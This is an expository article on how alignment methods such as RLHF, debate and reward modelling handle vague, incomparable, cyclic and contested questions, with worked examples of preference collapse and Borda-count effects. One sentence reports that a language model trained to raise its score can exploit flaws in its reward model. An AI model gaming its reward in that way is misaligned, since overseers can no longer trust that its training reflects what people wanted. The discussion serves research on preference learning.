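# How alignment proposals handle questions that have no determinate right answer

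## What it means for a question to have no determinate right answer

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people who build and use them. Their best-known proposals are methods of training and supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what people preferred. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people make these comparisons. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge look for ways to make a model report what it has worked out about the world, including things its users cannot see. Developers then measure the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. People who use these methods usually assume that a question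 has a right answer and that a good enough judge could recognise it. Yet people ask AI systems many questions that have no right answer, and many more where it is disputed whether one exists.

The assumption comes from the way machine learning works. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce a measured error, and measuring an error requires ground truth, the answer against which a trainer or tester scores a judgment or an output as right or wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two ways in which people supply it. If a person can do the task, such as classifying an image, they demonstrate it and the model imitates them. If they can only recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, they judge the model's attempts. Testing needs ground truth too, since a score of 80% means that 80% of the outputs matched the ground truth. *Eliciting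 latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains that when human evaluators are unsure what is going on, they will often answer wrongly, so nobody can build reliable training data from their answers.

Training can continue even when a question has no right answer. Irving and colleagues model their human judge as a function H that takes in a statement and returns only 1 for true or 0 for false. An annotator, meaning a person who labels data or compares outputs, often has to choose between two options as well. Each produces a label whether or not the question has a right answer, and a single label doesn't show which was the case.

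### Hard questions that do have an answer

A question is determinate if its meaning and the facts together fix one right answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Some determinate questions are extremely hard. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting all the prime numbers of up to n binary digits. Checking any one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check, and the best algorithm they cite needs roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 200. The question is still determinate because exactly one whole number is the correct count.

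Other determinate questions are simple, but the available evidence cannot settle them. If someone flips a coin and never reveals the result, the coin still landed heads or tails, but Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters could not usefully argue about which. New evidence can make such questions answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Detectives could decide some of these cases once they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. The entry contrasts these inquiries, where only the means of answering the question was inadequate, with cases where the question itself is incomplete.

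Most work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, aims at questions that are hard but have a determinate answer. A cleverer judge or a better sensor helps with those questions, but not with questions that have no determinate answer. It is therefore useful to tell the two kinds apart, but a question can seem to have an answer when it has none, or the reverse. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but one can locate the tail by following the body down from the rib cage. The physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the old question of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, and many physicists stopped asking it. A developer who assumed that every difficult question had no right answer would be repeating their mistake.

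### Vague and underspecified questions

A vague question is about a borderline case, where the concept does not settle the answer. An example is whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. His height is already known, so a more exact measurement will not help. Specifying a comparison group helps a little, but every group has its own borderline cases.

The sorites paradox shows what is odd about such concepts. A one-day-old human being is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into something else. But repeating that step 36,499 times makes a hundred-year-old a child, which is absurd. Blocking the argument seems to require accepting that childhood ends on an exact day, which most people find incredible. Some philosophers accept that there is such a day but hold that nobody can know which it is. On their view, every vague question is hard but has a determinate answer.

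A developer can set a cut-off, for instance by telling annotators to count everyone under eighteen as a child. This produces consistent labels, but they are correct answers to a slightly different question, because "child" does not mean "person under eighteen" in ordinary English, and a speaker cannot make it mean that just by intending to. Excluding the borderline cases is not straightforward either, because it also seems unclear where they begin. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but it is unclear exactly when twilight begins.

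An underspecified question leaves out something its answer depends on, such as a purpose, a person or a standard. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that every comparison of value needs a covering consideration, a respect in which the two things are compared. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete because it could be about chess, spelling or creativity. The complete form is "A is better than B with respect to V", where V is the covering consideration.

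A common example in AI training is a choice between two summaries of the same document. One gives only the conclusion in two lines, and the other keeps the figures and runs to a page. Someone deciding whether to read the document wants the short summary, and someone who will never read it probably wants the long one. If annotators are told only to pick the better summary, they have to imagine a reader, and they will not all imagine the same one.

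Underspecification is easier to repair than vagueness, because the person asking can supply the missing part. Ambiguity can be repaired in a similar way. A woman of eighty who mentions her children can explain that she means her offspring, whatever their age, but no such explanation settles a borderline case. Still, even a fully specified question may have no determinate answer. Two careers can be clearly ranked by financial stability but have no ranking at all by the sense of purpose they bring.

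### Incomparable options and the small-improvement argument

Options are incomparable when neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. Philosophers' terms vary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable, keeping "incomparable" for a narrower group that have no positive value relation at all. The wider sense of "incomparable" suits AI training better because a trainer who asks for a comparison expects one of three answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie.

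The main argument that all three verdicts can be wrong is the small-improvement argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version in 1986, about a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Chang's version compares careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher. With "better" always meaning "better as a career", it runs as follows.

1. The legal career (A) is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career (B).
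2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary (A+) is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B. An extra $1,000 does not settle the choice between law and philosophy.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equal to B.

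A small improvement to either option breaks a genuine tie. Someone choosing between two ten-pound notes has no reason to prefer either, but adding a penny to one settles the choice. A small bonus does not settle the choice between the careers. A trainer could test annotators in the same way by slightly improving one of two outputs they had called a tie and seeing whether they still call it one, although careless annotators would do so too.

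The reasoning in the argument is simple, so critics dispute the judgments in steps 1 and 3. Donald Regan and others reply that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, but we cannot tell which. This would explain the pattern, because a person who doesn't know whether law is much better or much worse than philosophy should not expect $1,000 to settle the question.

Chang answers with a case that ignorance is unlikely to explain. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you. Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this about coffee and tea but still plead ignorance about careers, where nobody has that kind of authority. For those harder cases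 she describes an appointments committee that studies two candidates' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. Anyone who pleads ignorance has to explain why careful people go wrong so regularly in such judgments. That demand is fair, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof, since a thorough committee can still be mistaken.

She also has a version of the argument that does not depend on a judgment about any actual pair. It starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophical one, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a career that is worse than philosophy into one that is better, then some legal career in the series, X, is neither better nor worse. X cannot be exactly as good as the philosophical career either, because then X plus fifty cents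 would be better than philosophy and X minus fifty cents would be worse. Those two careers differ by only one dollar, so the assumption rules this out.

This closely resembles the sorites paradox. Chang argues that the resemblance is misleading, but other philosophers, most influentially John Broome, take it as a sign that "better than" is vague and that the choice between law and philosophy is a borderline case. On their view, "Law is the better career" is neither true nor false, whereas on Raz's view it is false. Broome's argument depends on a disputed principle about comparatives, and several philosophers have produced counterexamples to it. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so there is no need to add another kind of relation between options. Opponents reply that if we simply decide to count a borderline case as "bald", no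 question remains, but a person who simply decides to count law as the better career still faces her original question.

Chang holds that many such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so they are comparable. If one small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Boot disagrees and thinks the small-improvement argument supports Raz's position rather than a fourth relation.

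Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone collecting labels. If the options are on a par, incomparable in Raz's sense, or a borderline case of "better", then none of the three usual verdicts (better, worse or equally good) is definitely correct. A correct verdict exists only if the difficulty is ignorance, and in that case a better-informed judge would come closer to it.

People often choose between incomparable options, and on one account of rational choice they can do so without making a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If careers in law and music are incomparable, either one meets the second, looser standard. By that standard, an AI system could recommend either career without making a mistake, but an answer key that listed only one would be wrong.

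### Preference cycles

Under the looser standard, a series of choices that each look justified can leave a person worse off. Suppose a musician swaps her career for a slightly worse version of the legal career, which the standard permits because the two are incomparable. She then swaps that for a music career slightly worse than her original one. Finally, she pays a small sum to return to the original, so she ends up in the same career with less money.

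In a preference cycle, A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so no option is best. Groups can have one even when every member has a clear and consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
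| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the three voters compare the options two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 choose A over B, voters 1 and 2 choose B over C, and voters 2 and 3 choose C over A, so each vote is decided 2 to 1. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another option.

Each question about a pair of options has a determinate answer here. For example, most of these voters prefer A to B. But there is no determinate answer to which option the majority likes best. The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the same example with Alice, Bob and Cory choosing a holiday destination. It notes that the situation is symmetric between the destinations, so the votes give no reason to favour any of them.

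A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet several reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce an ordering from any set of rankings, place one option above another if everyone prefers it, and let no single person dictate the result. It must also compare any two options using only how people rank those two. Because the theorem concerns rankings, one way around it is to let people grade the options instead.

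### Contested questions

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ. For example, two people may agree on what farm animals feel and how livestock affects the climate but disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, because they give different weight to the interests of animals. The main positions in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral claims, differ on whether such a question has a right answer.

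Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. A realist will normally treat the meat question as hard but determinate, and conclude that at least one of the two people is mistaken. But a realist can accept that some moral questions are vague or that some moral options are incomparable.

Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts, but they disagree about what follows. Expressivists think that a person who calls eating meat wrong is expressing an attitude, so the answer has no independent fact to match, although many of them still find a use for the word "true". Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to describe facts that don't exist, so it is false that eating meat, or anything else, is wrong. Other anti-realists tie the answer to what people would accept after long reflection.

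Relativists say that a moral claim is true or false relative to a moral framework, such as that of a society or a person. For them, a moral question that doesn't specify a framework is underspecified. Specifying one may well make the question determinate, and two people with different frameworks can give different answers and both be right.

Disagreement among annotators does not show which position is correct, because people disagree about determinate questions too. But a developer's position affects how they interpret a 60 to 40 split. A realist would conclude that at least one group is wrong. A relativist would ask which framework each group was using. An expressivist would see a difference in attitudes, and would then have to decide whose attitudes the model should follow.

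Incomparable options pose a problem on any of these views. Chang notes that her argument is neutral on whether values are objective, and Ronald de Sousa gave a version in 1974 in terms of only preference and indifference. Someone who thinks value is only preference still has to say what a judge should do when adding $1,000 to one option fails to break an apparent tie.

### Five test questions

Five questions serve as test cases for the alignment proposals. The diamond question comes from Christiano and colleagues, who imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault where someone may have tampered with the camera. They also discuss the chair question, which resembles the ship of Theseus puzzle. Irving and colleagues use the holiday question, a choice between Alaska and Bali, to illustrate a debate. The classifications fit the typical version of each question, but not every version. For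 example, a traveller who hates the cold will easily choose Bali.

- Is the diamond still in the vault? (determinate, for comparison)
- Alaska or Bali for a holiday? (incomparable)
- Is a chair replaced piece by piece the same chair? (vague)
- Is it wrong to eat meat? (contested)
- Which of two summaries is better? (underspecified)

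## Human feedback: what a single reward score does with disagreement

RLHF, the usual way to train a language model on people's judgments, relies on people saying which of two outputs they prefer. They can do this without an answer key, and as easily for a holiday destination or a moral question as for a sum. This makes RLHF look well suited to questions that have no determinate answer, but a difficulty arises when developers turn all the comparisons into one score per output.

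### From comparisons to a trained model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Second, they have the model write two answers to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Third, they train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

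The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the annotators' choices to the numbers. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The modeled probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scored of two responses is the logistic function of the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

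Xiao and colleagues explicitly state the standard assumption that a true reward model, which nobody can observe, generates the preferences. If one annotator picks A and another picks B, both choices count as noisy readings of the same difference in reward between the two answers. The formula does not separately represent two people who want different things. It also requires every comparison to have a winner and a loser, so it cannot record that one person thinks neither answer is better.

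A language model trained only to raise its score can end up exploiting flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible outcome of this training has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

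The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. When β is small, the scores dominate, and when β is large, the model stays close to where it started.

### A 60 to 40 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the holiday question, and 60 pick Bali while 40 pick Alaska. The scores fit best when P(Bali beats Alaska) is 0.6, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Nobody could tell from the scores whether 60 people loved Bali and 40 loved Alaska, or all 100 found the two incomparable and slightly livelier wording tipped the choice 60% of the time, because the gap would be the same.

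Suppose the starting model recommends each place half the time. With β = 1, the trained model recommends Bali at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and it recommends Bali 98% of the time. Developers choose β to stop the model from exploiting the reward model, but the same setting also determines how often users get the answer that 40% of annotators preferred.

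Whether 98% is a bad result depends on the question. If the annotators had been counting something and 40 of them had miscounted, everyone would want the majority answer every time. Even for the holiday question, recommending Bali to any one traveller is not a mistake by Sen's looser standard, since Bali is not worse than Alaska. The loss appears only across many users, because nearly all of them get the same suggestion.

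The starting model matters as well. The table applies the formula to the same 60 to 40 split with three different starting models.

| Starting share for Bali | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preferences almost vanish from the output, preference collapse. They note that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 split is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer. With the penalty, a lopsided starting model can cause collapse even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. The bottom row shows that the side that vanishes can be the majority.

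They checked how lopsided starting models are with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A short text and a long one can both recommend Bali, and the model's overall share for Bali is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that do. A lopsided ratio between two particular texts is therefore weaker evidence about the model's views. Their remedy, a different penalty that makes the model match the reward model's proportions, is one of several methods for preserving disagreement.

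### The answer that wins every vote can come second

When there are only two options, the majority's choice gets the higher score, but with three it may not get the highest. Suppose that three of five people rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2 in pairwise votes. If developers sample the three pairs equally often and fit Bradley-Terry scores, B still gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C.

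| Pair | People who prefer the first option | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages in the middle column. The best fit instead matches the sum of each answer's win rates. A's two win rates add up to 120% in both columns, and B's add up to 140% (40% against A and 100% against C), so B gets the higher score. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained model would give B about 95% of the time.

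The Borda count gives the same ranking. This voting rule here awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same example with colours and show that the third option changes the winner. If C is removed, A beats B by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score. Including C therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though nobody ranks C first and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

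Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the match with the Borda count holds generally, given unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its average probability of winning a comparison is higher.

Their theorem applies beyond voting to any hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the purpose they had in mind. In the summary question, the hidden context is the reader the annotator imagined. A reward model that receives only the document and the summary has to give the same score for a hurried reader as for a thorough one.

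Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grants then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but four in five comparisons favor leaving them out, so the chatbot learns to do that. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers proved that no method that uses only comparisons can therefore always recover the ranking by average usefulness.

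They also measured what happens when developers merge two standards. Annotators had labelled one half of an Anthropic dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The combined data didn't specify which standard made an answer better, so the combined model scored answers by a mixture of the two that no annotator had applied.

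A Borda count can produce a reasonable compromise. In the five-person example, it favors B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which two people rank last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency to favor compromises may be one reason some models' answers feel like "the safe average". Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect alternative. More serious complaints are that developers adopt the rule without deciding to, and that its result depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparisons.

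The theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. If the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the result can be worse than a Borda count, because the fitted scores can rank an answer above one that every annotator preferred to it (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). But if the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the pooled choices, the answer with the highest score wins every pairwise vote, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

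In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest why RLHF works well in practice despite such examples. Usually at most one annotator labels each pair, so each pair has a clear winner. They prove that the reward model then gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. In the five-person example, there is a 40% chance that whoever compares A with B prefers B. Where several people label the same pair, the researchers suggest taking a majority vote first and training on the winner. That would put A first, but the label would be the same for a 60 to 40 split as for a unanimous choice.

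### A cycle that looks like indifference

In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, each option wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by the same margin, so all three have the same average win rate and get the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain why no scores can fit the cycle. A two-thirds majority requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between two scores, so the three gaps from A to B to C and back to A should add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around a loop of any three numbers add up to zero. Equal scores are the best compromise, and they predict a 50-50 split on every pair.

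Annotators who had no preference and tossed a coin would also produce equal scores. A developer could still see the difference in the original comparisons, where two thirds of the choices go one way, but the language model trains only on the scores.

In theory, equal scores leave the starting model's proportions unchanged, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that the randomness of training will probably leave one answer slightly ahead. If the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time and β is 0.1, an accidental lead of 0.1 in score raises that answer's share from 33% to 58%.

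When preferences form cycles, some of a reward model's error remains however well the model distinguishes between answers. Reward models turn each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the score from that list. A coarse representation may give two different answers the same list and therefore the same score. A finer one separates them, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose cycles that the coarse one hid. They split the reward model's avoidable error into a part due to lost distinctions and a part due to preferences that no score can fit. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the first part fell and the second rose as the representation became finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

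How often cycles matter is less clear. Xiao and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, even with three annotators, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But a cycle among poor answers does little harm if a better answer beats them all.

### Three reasons for asking annotators

How developers should handle a 60 to 40 split among annotators depends on why they asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

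In the first role, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made an error, and the designers can overrule that judgment.

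Designers can use annotators' judgments as evidence. If the question is factual, such as the correct dose of a medicine, disagreement means that someone is wrong, and a majority vote makes sense provided that annotators are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If the designers want to know what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of what they are measuring, and they should keep the percentage of annotators who gave each answer. Coyne classifies Anthropic's early RLHF work as using judgments as evidence, because its researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

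Annotators with authority have some right to decide a dispute, much as a legislature does, and can settle it without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne argues that annotators gain this right by being a random or representative group that the designers have agreed to defer to. People whom a company picked because they agree with its researchers would not have this right.

| Role of annotators | What disagreement means | Treatment of a 60 to 40 split |
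|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Some annotators misjudged what the designers want | Use the majority label, or overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong | Use the majority label |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | The vote is divided | Apply a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Most of these roles replace the original question with another. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" becomes "What would the designers say?", "What do people here believe?" or "What did this group decide?" The new question can have a determinate answer even if the original has none, but it may also lack one. The designers may be unable to rank Alaska and Bali, and a group's votes can form a cycle.

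Annotators answer the original question only when their role is to provide evidence about a moral fact, and that requires moral facts to exist. Coyne accepts that the choice of role is effectively a metaethical question. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne rules out the evidence role and allows the other two. A moral realist would reply that the meat question does have an independent standard. This dispute affects the authority role less, because Coyne's case for it on politically controversial questions rests on legitimacy and would hold even if there were a fact of the matter.

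Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT told annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne expects some annotators to follow what they take to be company policy and others to use their own judgment, and suggests that this partly explains why they so often disagree. If so, clearer instructions would remove some of the disagreement. Coyne also recommends separate training processes for separate qualities, since a chatbot's tone and its factual accuracy call for different annotator roles.

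### Whether annotators have a preference to report

All three roles presuppose that an annotator has a judgment to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random responses, which researchers call non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and it changes with the wording or with whatever they happen to notice.

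Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two AI training datasets in which annotators gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

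They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and answer. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be the result of misreading or confusion, and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these figures do not show how many annotations in general lack an underlying preference.

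Some of this instability is to be expected if a question has no determinate answer. One annotator gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply is balanced but evasive, and if neither quality outweighs the other, the score may depend on which one the annotator has in mind that day. A reward model trained on either score would learn a definite value that the annotator does not hold.

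Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies did not cancel out across many annotators, as random ones would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

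### How much of the disagreement is noise

The defence of ordinary RLHF is that, for many tasks, one answer is better and disagreement is mostly error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers correctly by average usefulness if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

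Overall disagreement rates cannot show whether annotators are making mistakes or have different preferences. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 23% and 37% from early RLHF work at OpenAI and Anthropic. If every comparison had a right answer and each annotator independently found it about 76% of the time, two annotators would disagree on 37% of comparisons. A majority of five would then be right about 90% of the time, so noise would be manageable. But two annotators would also disagree 37% of the time if 76% of people firmly preferred one answer and the rest firmly preferred the other.

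Asking the same person twice can separate these explanations, because someone who makes random errors will also disagree with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Different people agreed much less, with scores of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These annotators apparently had stable but different ideas of what makes two answers similar. But the study did not measure which answer they preferred, and a one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale.

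How annotators read offers some evidence that their disagreements come from both error and real difficulty. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, which suggests that some disagreement comes from carelessness. It also found that annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often. More careful reading would probably help those who didn't reread, but those who went back and forth had already looked repeatedly, and the answers may have been close in quality or impossible to compare.

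Another defence is that people do differ, but the resulting loss is usually small. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compares the average usefulness of an RLHF-trained model with the best achievable. If the answers that annotators compare come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs, RLHF can do nearly as well as the best possible model. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring for developers who want to serve a varied population well on average. But the result assumes that each answer has a definite usefulness for each person, which is in doubt when someone can't rank Alaska and Bali.

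## Reward models that keep disagreement instead of averaging it

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the information about disagreement that a single score loses. These methods lead to different behaviour even in two simple cases, the 60 to 40 split between Bali and Alaska and Condorcet's three-voter cycle. A developer who adopts one of them is therefore also choosing how to treat people who disagree.

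### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary scores follow the Borda count, also proposed a repair called distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends heavily on hidden context, such as who is judging it or by what standard. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

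P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training looks for the means and deviations that make the annotators' choices most probable. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that half the annotators love and half hate.

To match the 60 to 40 split, the fraction in the formula must equal about 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined deviation of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined deviation of 10. A developer would need comparisons with other answers to tell which case is right. For example, an answer that wins about half the time against both excellent and poor rivals probably has a large deviation.

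The bell-curve version cannot represent the three-voter cycle. One bell curve beats another more than half the time only if its mean is higher, and three means cannot form a loop in which each is higher than the next. The other version can produce cycles, just as three specially numbered dice can each beat the next in a loop. But with independent ranges, the win rates in a three-way cycle cannot all exceed about 62%, and each win rate in Condorcet's cycle is 67%.

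The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic data that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data was missing something, even though the model had no information about which standard each annotator used.

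Detecting the problem was not enough to fix it. The ordinary combined model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, and the new models did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when the researchers used the average of each answer's range. The rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% only when they used a score near the bottom of the range, at the 1% mark. This cautious rule suits jailbreaks, where developers would rather have the model refuse than risk harm. On the meat question, it would favour a reply that nobody strongly dislikes, which may well be a vague one. Under either rule, the language model trains on one number per answer.

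### Several reward models that vote like the annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a small weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of reward models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Developers then train a separate language model on each reward model.

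Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 60 to 40 split. Three equally weighted reward models, each with the ranking of one of Condorcet's voters, reproduce all the two-thirds majorities in the cycle. This works because each voter's own ranking is consistent.

The method does not require records of which annotator gave which label, but it cannot recover the real camps. Suppose every pair among three answers splits 50 to 50. Half the annotators may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, in which case B is nobody's favourite. Or annotators may be spread evenly over all six rankings, in which case B is the favourite of a third of them. A set of reward models that matched either population would be perfectly calibrated. If people found the two holidays incomparable and split 60 to 40 by picking one on a whim, a calibrated set would also represent them as two camps with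 confident preferences.

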